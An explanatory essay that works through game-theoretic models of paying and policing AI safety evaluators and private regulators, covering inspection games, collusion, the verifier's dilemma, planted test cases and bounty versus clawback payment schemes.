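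Let e stand for how much influence the company leaves behind. In the simplest version, m tests expose it with probability 1 − exp(−me). Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, and the auditor can't affect the company's choice because it keeps its plans secret. It then picks the number of tests that brings in the most fines after costs:

| Influence left behind (e) | Tests | Chance of detection |
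|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 4.8 | 29% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |

The auditor runs about as many tests on a very careless company as on a fairly careful one, because gross violations are easy to find. When more people request data deletion, thorough removal costs the company more and it becomes less careful. If fines are high and requests are already common, the auditor responds by testing less. Lin and colleagues note that China has recently required fewer data audits while some EU countries have increased theirs. This fits the model, but two cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

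They also find that the auditor always does better by announcing its inspection rate in advance. This may not be good for the public, because the auditor's payoff includes revenue from fines. An auditor that cares enough about this money announces a lower rate than it would have chosen in secret, and the company becomes less careful. Parliaments that let an overseer keep the fines it collects should probably worry about this.

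### An inspector that wants to find violations

Apart from this interest in revenue, the inspectors in these games act in the public interest. The hospital would rather catch a violation than miss it. Truong and colleagues call their evaluator "benevolent", and Burnat and Davidson describe their auditor as a planner that cares about social welfare. The auditor in the unlearning game also values compliance for its own sake.

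A commercial evaluator that loses B = 2 by reporting a failure may have the opposite preference. If such an evaluator chooses the test in the example with two risks and one test slot, it can always test for the second risk while the developer neglects the first. The test comes back clean, and every sentence in the report may be true. The evaluator ran the test and hid no results, but it chose a test that the developer would pass.

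The overseer can prevent this by making the random draw itself and telling the evaluator which test to run. An algorithm for choosing tests is therefore more useful to the overseer than to an evaluator with an incentive to please its client.

### Choosing which reports to back-check

The overseer could also use these algorithms on the evaluators. The targets would be clean reports, and the temptation would be what each evaluator gains by issuing a false one. If two evaluators stood to gain 10 and 6, and the overseer could do only one perfect back-check, it should check the first with probability 0.625, by the same arithmetic as before. An evaluator that depends on one large client would get more back-checks than one with many small clients, even if neither had done anything wrong.

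In the hospital model, an inspection never leads to a fine for an innocent person, but a back-check can contradict an honest report. With the usual numbers, 9.1% of an honest evaluator's clean reports are on unsafe models. If the two tests miss dangers independently, a second test with a detection rate of 0.6 would contradict about 5.5% of those clean reports. It would contradict 12% of the reports from an evaluator that always reports clean.

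So if the overseer fined evaluators whenever a back-check contradicted their reports, it would fine honest evaluators almost half as often as rubber stamps. To avoid this, it would need to check the records of the first test and fine only evaluators that had not done the work or had hidden what they found.

The overseer would also have to estimate how tempted each evaluator is, which depends on private contracts and hopes of future work. Das and colleagues offer a method for an agency that doesn't know who it is dealing with and has to learn from results, but the agency must still know the payments and penalties. The method also takes many rounds, and AI evaluators issue few reports.

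Heavier penalties for evaluators would also affect how often an overseer back-checks their work. In Gao and colleagues' model of financial auditing, an overseer that commits to a checking rate in advance should check more when the penalty rises, because each check has a greater effect on how hard auditors work. An overseer that decides afterwards checks less, because it expects the auditors to have been careful. With one illustrative set of values, quadrupling the penalty raises the committed overseer's checking rate from about 27% to 32%, and lowers the rate from about 25% to 24% for an overseer that decides afterwards and has no private hints.

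A back-checker that depends on the developer for access or future work has the same reason as the first evaluator to find nothing, so the overseer may need to use its own staff for back-checks.

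## A paid evaluator that can test, skip the test or hide a failure

A paid evaluator can run the full test on an AI model and report what it finds, skip the test and report clean, or run the test, find a breach and report clean anyway. The worked example below shows which option pays the evaluator best. It combines standard parts from the economics of auditing, inspection and collusion, and doesn't come from any single paper.

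### What it takes to get an honest test

Suppose the evaluator has already run the test and found a breach. Reporting it costs the evaluator B = 2 in lost business. Hiding it costs nothing unless the false clean report later comes to light, which happens with probability q = 0.2 and costs L. So the evaluator reports the failure if

qL ≥ B

which means that L must be at least 10. The cost of the test is irrelevant here, because the evaluator has already spent the money.

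Before the test, honesty is more expensive. Testing costs c = 0.5, and it makes a difference only if the model is unsafe and the test reveals the breach, which happens with probability πd, or 12%. In that case the evaluator reports the failure and loses B, instead of issuing a false clean report and losing qL on average. So the evaluator runs a real test if πd(qL − B) ≥ c, or

qL ≥ B + c/(πd)

With the usual numbers, the right-hand side is 2 + 4.17 = 6.17, so L must be at least 30.8. If only 5% of false clean reports are ever discovered, L must be at least 123.

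An evaluator with more than 30.8 to lose runs the test and reports clean 88% of the time (1 − πd). An evaluator with less to lose skips the test and reports clean every time. An L of 30 therefore does no more good than an L of zero, unless someone else ensures the test is run. If an overseer can do this, perhaps by sending someone to watch, an L of 10 is enough.

This evaluator never gains by paying for a test and then hiding a failure, because skipping the test produces the same report for less money. Hidden failures should therefore turn up mainly where a contract, a law or an onlooker forced the evaluator to test. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) similarly distinguish between paying a supervisor to stop monitoring and agreeing with the supervisor to misreport the result. They find that an employer can ignore payments to stop monitoring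 if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Consistent with this, if a test here cost 0.05 instead of 0.5, the L needed for real testing would be 12.1, not much more than the 10 needed for honest reporting.

About two thirds of the 6.17 comes from the cost of testing, and a third from the wish to keep the client. An evaluator with no ties to the developer (B = 0) would still skip the test unless L was at least 20.8. In this example, the cost of testing matters more than the lack of independence, which debates about evaluators tend to focus on.

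The calculation also assumes that the penalty L applies even to an evaluator that tested properly and missed the danger. If the overseer checked the test records and excused honest misses, the L needed to get the evaluator to do real testing would drop from 30.8 to 18.5, because testing properly would then protect it from the penalty.

### Fees, and who can take them away

The evaluator's fee appears in neither condition. If the developer pays a flat fee whatever the evaluator does, the fee adds the same amount to the payoff from all three choices, so doubling it doesn't change which choice is best for the evaluator.

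*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) begins with a similar point. It models an organisation in which an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor has no reason to lie if their pay doesn't depend on what they report and they have no secret deal with the worker. Fixed pay is enough in this model because the supervisor sees the evidence without any effort. An evaluator that has to run tests to get its evidence also needs a reason to run them.

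Future fees are part of B if the developer can take them away, and part of L if a regulator can do so by withdrawing a licence. This is the attraction of having regulators or insurers pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think this idea deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Now suppose an evaluator has N equal clients, each worth B, and the only penalty for a false clean report is the loss of its licence. Reporting a failure loses one client, and being caught in a false report loses all N, so L = NB. The evaluator reports a failure it has found only if

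qNB ≥ B, or qN ≥ 1

The size of the fee cancels out again. The evaluator needs five clients at q = 0.2 and 20 at q = 0.05. With four clients and q = 0.2, it would hide the failure whatever each client paid.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, made this argument about accounting firms. An auditor that already knows a client's books earns more from that client than a newcomer would, so it loses money if the client leaves. But if someone catches it cheating, it loses its income from all its other clients. DeAngelo concluded that bigger audit firms should be more independent.

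Few companies build the most capable AI models, so a specialist evaluator might struggle to find five of them as clients and could hardly find 20. A large consulting firm has many clients in other industries, but those clients would help only if they were likely to leave over a false report about an AI model.

Getting the evaluator to run the test at all takes more clients. The condition becomes B(qN − 1) ≥ c/(πd), which requires 16 clients if each is worth 2. Bigger fees do help here if qN is above 1. If each client were worth 10, eight clients would be enough.

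But an evaluator can lose its licence only once, so the threat of losing it is a weak deterrent to cheating on every test. If an evaluator with 16 clients skips every test, there is a 48% chance that at least one false report comes to light, so it expects to lose about 15.3. Testing all 16 models honestly costs it 8 for the tests, about 3.8 in lost clients and 7.3 from the risk that an honest miss comes to light, or 19.1 in total, so it loses less by skipping them all. If the overseer excused honest misses, testing everything would cost only 11.8, which is less than the expected loss from skipping.

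Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two earlier studies which found that financial auditors report *more* conservatively on clients that are large relative to the local office, even though the office depends more on them. This may be because the collapse of a big client attracts more lawsuits and attention, so q and L rise along with B. It isn't clear that anyone would sue an AI evaluator in the same way.

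### When developers respond

So far the unsafe share has stayed at 20% whatever the evaluator did. Suppose it instead depends on developers, who can gain G = 3 by cutting their safety work but lose P = 10 if a test exposes them. Let L = 35, which is enough to make the evaluator test every model when 20% are unsafe.

As in the earlier inspection example, if the evaluator tested every model, every developer would do the work, and testing would no longer be worth its cost.

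The only equilibrium is mixed. The evaluator must be indifferent between testing and skipping, which fixes the unsafe share:

π = c / (d(qL − B)) = 0.5 / (0.6 × 5) = 16.7%

Developers must be indifferent between doing the work and cutting it, which fixes the probability of a test:

G / (dP) = 3 / 6 = 50%

Tests then expose 5% of all models (16.7% × 0.5 × 0.6). The other 95% get clean reports, and 12.3% of those models are unsafe.

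If an overseer could commit to testing slightly more than half of all models, every developer would do its safety work. Without that commitment, the evaluator here tests half of them, and one model in six is unsafe. In Khalil (1997), *Auditing Without Commitment*, a principal that can't commit audits more often than one that can, and must still accept some noncompliance.

Changing the two penalties has very different effects:

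| Evaluator's loss (L) | Developer's loss (P) | Unsafe share | Models tested | Clean reports | Unsafe among clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 16.7% | 50% | 95.0% | 12.3% |
| 35 | 20 | 16.7% | 25% | 97.5% | 14.5% |
| 70 | 10 | 6.9% | 50% | 97.9% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 41.7% | 50% | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the developer's penalty makes clean reports slightly less trustworthy. If the evaluator kept testing half of all models, the higher penalty would make developers more careful. Testing would then no longer be worthwhile for the evaluator, so it would cut back until developers were as tempted to be careless as before. The share of unsafe models ends up unchanged, and the evaluator runs half as many tests.

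Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this result famous with a game between drivers and the police. In the game, a higher fine for speeding doesn't change how often drivers speed, but it makes the police patrol less often. People who expect otherwise commit what Tsebelis calls the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". They treat the chance of meeting a police officer like the chance of rain, even though the police react to what drivers do.

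Rewards for good behaviour have the same problem. If a government paid developers a subsidy of 1 for doing their safety work, the gain from cutting that work would fall from 3 to 2. The evaluator would respond by testing only a third of models. The unsafe share would still be 16.7%, and 13.8% of the models with clean reports would be unsafe.

Tsebelis advises changing the inspector's incentives instead, and doubling L does work in the table. It makes testing worthwhile at a lower unsafe share, so that share has to fall further before the evaluator starts skipping tests. This works only if q stays the same. If whoever looks for false clean reports made less effort as L rose, and q fell by half, qL would still be 7 and nothing would improve. The uncommitted overseer in the model from Gao and colleagues did make less effort, but only slightly.

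*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that the paradox fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only for small enough changes and a limited set of choices. In the AI example, the size of the change matters because the paradox applies only once P passes 5. If P were 4, even testing every model would deter nobody, so raising P to 10 would reduce the unsafe share from 100% to 16.7%.

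Tsebelis had claimed that the result still holds when the police move first, because if they patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers obey, and then the police want to patrol less. That incentive is real, but it matters only if the police are free to change their patrol rate, so much of this dispute is about whether they can commit to one.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) conclude that Tsebelis's result holds in some cases but not others. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. The advice to work on the inspector's incentives can also backfire in some versions of the game, as Andreozzi (2004) argues in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*.

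Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought the thief 5 points, and the fine was either 6 or 25 points. In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, both fell, and the effect on theft seemed stronger. Rauhut and Junker think the participants weren't calculating enough for the paradox to hold fully.

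Developers and evaluators may not be either. An evaluator would test less often only after noticing that developers had become more careful, which could take years with so few reports to go on. So a bigger penalty for developers would probably deter some of them, but fewer than a calculation that assumes a fixed testing rate suggests.

The same game occurs in the training of AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one model solves programming problems and another decides whether to flag its answers. The two models adapt only gradually, so the researchers kept adjusting the rewards during training to stop them settling into a bad pattern, whereas a legislature can't revise its penalties after every batch of reports. These adjustments cut made-up content in the code by up to 52% compared with the best alternative.

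### Why the clean rate doesn't measure honesty

The share of clean reports is 97.5% when P is doubled and 97.9% when L is doubled, so an overseer that looked only at this share could hardly tell the two cases apart. But models with clean reports are almost three times as likely to be unsafe when P is doubled as when L is.

The clean rate can also fall when models get safer. With L at 10, nobody tests anything and every report is clean. Raising L to 20 lowers the clean rate to 87.5%. The public would see failures for the first time and might reasonably think AI models had become more dangerous, even though the unsafe share had fallen from 100% to 42%.

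Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, study this problem for any authority that sees only how many offenders an inspector catches. In their simplest example, the share of people who offend is one minus the chance of detection. Out of every 100 people, a lax inspector who detects 20% of offences faces 80 offenders and catches 16, while a strict one who detects 80% faces 20 and also catches 16. If the authority pays by the number caught, the inspector will choose the lax policy because it is less work for the same money.

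The number of false clean reports that later come to light is a better guide. With the original penalties, about 2.3 would surface for every 100 models. Doubling P would raise this to 2.8, and doubling L would lower it to 1.0. This ranking of the three cases is correct as long as q stays the same, but the numbers are small and may take a long time to collect.

### Side deals

The client value of 2 assumes that an unhappy developer simply takes its business elsewhere. But a developer that is about to lose 10 has a reason to offer the evaluator more than that. With L at 35, hiding a failure costs the evaluator 7 in expected penalties and saves it 2 in lost business. A side payment of more than 5 would therefore make hiding profitable, and the developer would pay up to 10. (It would pay a little less if it also expected to suffer when the truth came out.)

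To rule out such a deal, qL must be at least B + P = 12, so L must be at least 60. If P doubles to 20, L must be at least 110.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies shareholders who rely on an auditor's reports about a manager. Its central point is that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe that the manager can offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence isn't desirable even if there is no limit on punishments. They also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but don't. An AI evaluator that a developer hires is external in the everyday sense, but it may collude like an internal auditor if the developer can reward it for a favourable report.

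Spengler (2012) finds a similar asymmetry in a game about bribing officials. Heavier penalties for the person offering the bribe lead to fewer offers but more completed corrupt deals, and heavier penalties for the official have the opposite effects.

The main danger is probably favours rather than cash bribes. Tirole argues that hidden rewards are usually not money, because money leaves evidence. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. A developer could offer an evaluator early access to a new model, free computing credits or a job for one of the evaluator's staff, all of which also have innocent explanations.

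*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) looks at a principal that hasn't committed to auditing. An auditor that colludes risks being detected later, a risk much like qL here. If the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, hiring an auditor can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud.

Tirole also thinks long relationships make collusion easier, because the two sides have time to return favours. Organisations can respond by rotating supervisors or hiring outside consultants, though outsiders often see less of the evidence. Embedding evaluators inside AI companies involves the same trade-off. Suppose embedding raises the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9, but the closer relationship raises B from 2 to 4. In the equilibrium with L = 35, the unsafe share rises from 16.7% to 18.5%. The evaluator runs the better test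 on only a third of the models, and 13.7% of models with clean reports are unsafe, up from 12.3%. The gain from embedding disappears unless L rises as well.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in designing blockchains, shared records that no single party controls. Many blockchains rely on volunteers or paid verifiers to check other people's work. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes the *verifier's dilemma*, in which a system that deters all cheating gives its verifiers no reason to check, but the system isn't secure if nobody checks.

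They prove that if honest work always passes and checking costs anything, no system of rewards and penalties can produce an equilibrium in which everyone is always honest. A large reward for catching cheats doesn't solve this, because as cheating becomes rarer, the expected value of any fixed reward eventually falls below the cost of checking.

*opML* (2024) describes a way to check the results of machine-learning models on a blockchain, and finds a mixed equilibrium much like the one for AI evaluators. The probability of cheating equals the cost of a check divided by what the checker gains by catching a cheat. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) finds both a lower and an upper bound on the best number of checkers, so adding more of them isn't a complete solution.

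A more promising remedy is to plant errors, so there is always something to find. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random attention tests for verifiers and calculates that rare tests with modest penalties can keep them all alert.

An overseer could try this with AI evaluators by occasionally sending them a model that it knows to be unsafe, disguised as an ordinary job. Suppose that missing a planted breach always costs the evaluator L = 35. (Reporting one costs it no business, since there is no real client to offend.) Testing then pays even if every real model is safe, as long as the share of planted jobs is at least

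c / (dL) = 0.5 / 21 = 2.4%

or about one job in 42. The evaluator tests everything, so developers do their safety work, and the honest outcome becomes stable.

Passing off a planted model as a real developer's new product would be hard in practice, and evaluators might learn to spot the sort of breach overseers plant. A test with a detection rate of 0.6 also misses 40% of planted breaches, so an honest evaluator would lose 0.33 per job on average unless the overseer excused evaluators whose records showed they had done the work.

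Planting errors also requires somebody trustworthy to keep track of which errors were planted. To avoid relying on such a person, Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with payments that depend on how each verifier's report compares with the others'. If the other verifiers are honest, one that hasn't checked anything can't expect to make money. An overseer could do something similar with two evaluators, but only if they hadn't agreed in advance to file clean reports.

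### Evaluators with a mission or a reputation

Many people who test AI models do it because they worry about the dangers, so it seems unfair to model them as caring only about money. Suppose an evaluator minds letting an unsafe model through as much as it would mind losing 5, whether or not anyone finds out. With L at 35, this roughly halves the unsafe share, from 16.7% to 8.3%. The verifier's dilemma still affects this evaluator, because someone who cares about catching dangerous models has better uses for their time than testing ones they believe are safe.

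An evaluator that tests every model out of a sense of duty avoids this problem, but a few such evaluators may not help much. Suppose 30% of evaluators always test and report honestly, the rest do whatever pays most, and developers don't know which kind they will get. The others cut back to testing 29% of their models, so the overall testing rate stays at 50% and the unsafe share stays at 16.7%. If more than half of evaluators were dutiful, every developer would do its safety work, and the tests the other evaluators skipped would do no harm. But a developer that can choose its evaluator will try to avoid the dutiful ones.

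The overseer also can't easily tell whether an evaluator is honest. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), a principal that wants to prevent collusion has to reward both honest and dishonest auditors for turning down bribes. This can cost so much that the principal does better by letting the dishonest ones collude.

Reputation alone may not be enough to replace formal penalties. L already includes the future income an evaluator would lose, which is large if it expects to stay in business for decades. But at a discount rate of 10%, an L of 30.8 is equivalent to losing a profit of about $3.1 million a year for ever, which may be more than a small evaluator makes. Delay weakens the threat further. A loss of 35 that arrives after three years is worth only 26.3 today, which isn't enough to make the evaluator test when the unsafe share is 20%.

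It also matters who the evaluator has a reputation with. If developers do the hiring, an evaluator known for finding failures may lose work. Being strict benefits the evaluator only if regulators, insurers or customers insist on a strict one.

Working with the same people year after year could make an evaluator more or less honest. In Tirole's example, a professor who will be writing references for years has some reason not to overpraise every student. But Tirole expects supervisors to side more often with the people they supervise, because those people know immediately whether a report was more favorable than the evidence justified. A developer that cut its safety work and got a clean report knows that the evaluator either missed the problem or kept quiet, and can often tell which from the evaluator's questions. The overseer can judge only from the reports it receives over time, so it learns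 far more slowly.

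## Bounties and clawbacks: a model of competing private AI regulators

A flat fee from the developer gives an evaluator no reason to test carefully. A government could add a payment that depends on the evaluator's work, most obviously a bounty for each unsafe developer caught. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue that this bounty would fail. They recommend paying evaluators whether or not they catch an unsafe developer, and taking the money back from any that miss one.

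### Private regulators with a government licence

Their model is about *regulatory markets*, a proposal that Jack Clark, of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first put forward in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't write technical rules for AI fast enough. Industry bodies can, but nobody elected them to decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that the government choose the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and that private firms work out how to achieve them.

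The government licenses several of these private regulators. Every company in the industry has to hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because a regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the government's targets.

Hadfield and Clark's main AI example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. In this example, the government sets a date by which developers must sign up with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts grants licences to companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and revise the requirement as they learn more.

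Hadfield and Clark admit that private regulators may help their clients cheat. They think a government could police the regulators more easily than the industry itself, because it might have five or ten regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose each other. But the government has to fund this oversight adequately. They blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on underfunded oversight by the US aviation authority.

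### Who moves when

In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to be high quality or low quality. High quality costs 1 more than low quality, so without government money the two kinds earn r_h = −1 and r_l = 0. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h = 0.6, and a low-quality one with probability p_l = 0. (These are the paper's numbers and units, and they replace the usual ones.)

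Developers see what their regulator has chosen and then decide whether to be safe. They are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. In the paper's main example, skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Each developer's payoff then depends on its regulator and its rival:

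| Regulator | Developer | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High quality | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| High quality | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

(The published payoff formulas leave the speed advantage out of one entry. The 60 and the 44 include it, as the paper's definitions require.)

Under a low-quality regulator, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Both then get 30, but each would get 49 if both were safe. Under a high-quality regulator, a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does. Bova and colleagues use the term *dilemma zone* for the conditions in which developers choose to be unsafe but would be better off if all were safe. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%.

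### Two ways to pay a regulator

The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones, so it can't simply pay for quality, and a flat payment wouldn't help. Bova and colleagues compare two conditional payments, both of size g:

- A *bounty* goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe developer.
- A *vigilant* payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer.

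(The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024), calls the bounty an "adversarial incentive" and the regulators "auditors".)

With g = 1.2, the regulator's payoffs are:

| Developers are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | r_h = −1 | r_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | r_h + g·p_h = −0.28 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g·p_h² = −0.57 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |
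| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | r_h = −1 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |

The squares are there apparently because two developers race each other and the regulator has to catch both to keep its payment.

*Backward induction* solves a game like this by starting with the last decision and working back. The developers move last. In the dilemma zone they will be safe under a high-quality regulator and unsafe under a low-quality one, so only the bottom row of the table matters.

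When a regulator on a bounty invests in quality, its developers choose to be safe, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It gets 0 if it doesn't invest, so it doesn't, and the developers are unsafe. The size of the bounty, g, makes no difference because a high-quality regulator never collects it. If low-quality regulators sometimes caught somebody, a bigger bounty would make low quality more attractive.

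The example slightly understates what bounties can do, because a bounty of 1.2 is too small to pay for quality even when every developer is unsafe. The bounty would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A bounty above that might work for a while in an industry full of unsafe developers, but it would stop working once they noticed the better regulators.

On the vigilant payment, a regulator chooses high quality if

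r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With the paper's numbers, g must be more than 1/(1 − 0) = 1, so 1.2 is enough. The detection rate of high-quality regulators doesn't appear in the condition, but it has to be high enough to deter developers. If low-quality regulators caught half of unsafe developers instead of none, g would have to be above 1.33, and 1.2 would be too low.

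The 2024 version also tests a mix of the two schemes. Turning 10% of the money into bounties does little harm, but turning 20% into bounties ruins the market for high-quality regulators. This follows from the condition that a high-quality regulator needs a vigilant payment of more than 1. With a total of 1.2, less than a sixth of the money can go to bounties. By the same arithmetic, adding a small bounty to a full vigilant payment should be harmless, so the result isn't evidence that every bounty does harm.

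### Why some regulators slip back

Backward induction assumes that regulators and developers can foresee each other's reactions. Bova and colleagues also study an evolutionary version of the model, in which 50 regulators and 50 developers learn by imitation. From time to time, one of them looks at a randomly chosen peer and is more likely to copy the peer's strategy if the peer is earning more. Very occasionally, one tries a new strategy at random.

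These experiments are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over its whole group before the next one appears. The model therefore moves between six states, and in each one all the regulators behave alike and all the developers behave alike. The researchers calculate how much time the model spends in each state.

Under the bounty, regulators settle into low quality and developers in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. Under the vigilant payment, high-quality regulators are common, but they don't last for ever:

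1. All regulators are high quality, and developers are safe because they are being watched.
2. While this lasts, a developer that would be safe anyway earns the same as one that is safe only under a good regulator. Developers can therefore drift into being safe by habit.
3. If they do, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so the regulators stop investing.
4. Unsafe developers now do better than safe ones, and the others copy them.
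5. With every developer unsafe, high quality earns −0.57 and low quality earns 0. No regulator gains by improving until developers happen to drift back to watching what regulators do.

Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, find a similar decline without imitation. In their model, a monitor has to keep investing to maintain its ability to detect manipulation. When it detects nothing, people lose faith in that ability, and manipulation becomes more tempting. The monitor then invests less and lets its skills decay, even though it could have prevented manipulation forever.

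Large AI developers probably think further ahead than the imitators in the evolutionary model, as the 2023 preprint acknowledges, so they may not gradually adopt safe habits. There are also few of them, and in the 2024 version, cutting the number of developers from 50 to 10 makes their behaviour noisier and the vigilant payment less effective. Cutting the number of regulators to 10 changes nothing.

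### If the government doesn't find out

The government in the model always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe developer. Suppose it discovers this only with probability q. A low-quality regulator that catches nobody then keeps its payment with probability 1 − q, and the condition for high quality becomes

g > (r_l − r_h) / q

At the usual discovery rate of 0.2, g must be above 5, and at 0.05 it must be above 20. The government has to pay this amount to every regulator for every developer, and be able to recover it years later, perhaps from a firm that has already spent it. Holding the money in escrow would make it easier to recover.

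This is still much cheaper than motivating the paid evaluator in the earlier testing condition. With a testing cost of 0.5 and q at 0.2, a vigilant payment of 2.5 is enough, whereas an evaluator with no ties to the developer needed to have 20.8 at stake. That evaluator's test mattered only in the 12% of cases where it would find a breach, but a regulator's decision matters every time because skimping on quality makes its developers unsafe.

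A fine on top of the clawback would let the government pay less up front. In the 2024 version, a large enough penalty on auditors whose clients cause a disaster eliminates low-quality auditing except where the risks are very small. But if the government also fined good auditors for risks they missed in good faith, all auditors might leave the market.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), Weil, a law professor, argues that the need for a capable government undermines the whole proposal, because a government able to second-guess private regulators' technical judgments would have much less reason to use them. Hadfield and Clark's answer is that a few regulators are easier to watch than many companies. This is a good argument for banks or employers using AI, but much weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies build. Hadfield and Clark concede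 that an industry of two or three companies would struggle to support competing regulators.

The government's own inspectors or their supervisors might also be open to corruption. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers a chain of selfish monitors, each watching the next. If rewards and punishments are limited and neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt deals, monitoring fails completely. Bova and colleagues don't model collusion, though they expect corrupting many regulators to be harder for a developer than corrupting one.

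### If developers can't see quality

The vigilant payment beats the bounty only in the bottom row of the payoff table, where developers respond to their regulator's quality. If developers can't observe that quality, most of the difference between the two disappears.

Suppose a regulator oversees one developer, which is unsafe with probability x whatever the regulator does. Investing in high quality costs the regulator 1 and raises the chance of catching an unsafe developer by 0.6x. Each extra catch earns the regulator g under a bounty, or saves it from losing g under a vigilant payment, so the investment is worthwhile only if 0.6x·g is more than 1. With 20% of developers unsafe, g must be above 8.3 under both schemes, but the bounty costs the government far less because the government rarely has to pay it.

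Developers can probably observe quite a lot about an evaluator, since they know how many people it sent, how long they stayed and what they asked for. But a developer that can see this before hiring anyone can also avoid the strictest regulator. Regulatory markets let developers choose their regulator, whereas the model assigns one to each developer. The model reflects shopping around only in its assumption that high-quality regulators earn less. Bova and colleagues leave competition between regulators for later work, so their result applies best to a scheme in which someone other than the developer assigns the regulator.

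A bounty could also work if the government planted unsafe models among the real ones, like the planted errors that keep blockchain verifiers alert. With a bounty of 20, just over 8% of the jobs would have to be planted. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies the general problem of motivating a monitor and finds contracts that can do so even when monitoring is costly and nobody else sees what the monitor observes.

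### Too little detection, or too much

The vigilant scheme also relies on high-quality regulators detecting unsafe developers often enough. In the numerical example, developers become safe only if that detection rate is above about 43%. At 30%, developers would stay unsafe even under high-quality regulators, which would then lose most of their payments and stop investing.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the government could estimate the rate from the reliability of existing audits, but they worry that the estimate might come too late. When regulation works, the rate is harder to estimate, because safe developers cause few accidents by which to judge regulators. The government could judge regulators by smaller lapses instead, provided the methods that catch small lapses also catch serious ones.

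The model can also produce too much regulation. If skipping safety work saves a lot of time and adds little risk, a strict regulator slows down developers that, on the model's accounting, should have gone ahead. A government agency with the same 60% detection rate would deter every unsafe developer in the dilemma zone, but it would also punish developers outside it. Private regulators on vigilant payments tend to give up outside the zone because they keep losing their money. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe. The failsafe would be less welcome if the developers that regulators couldn't deter were also the most dangerous.

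The basic model oddly measures social welfare by the developers' combined payoffs alone, and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. As an illustration, the paper supposes that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping safety makes development about four times as fast. It concludes that auditing would mostly over-regulate them. On these numbers, unsafe development is worth about twice as much as safe development (0.5 × 4), even though half of it ends in disaster. This leaves out harm to everybody else. When the paper adds outside harms worth, for example, 20% of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities quickly, auditing looks much better. Someone worried about biological weapons would presumably use a higher figure.

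### Insurers, deposits and bounty hunters

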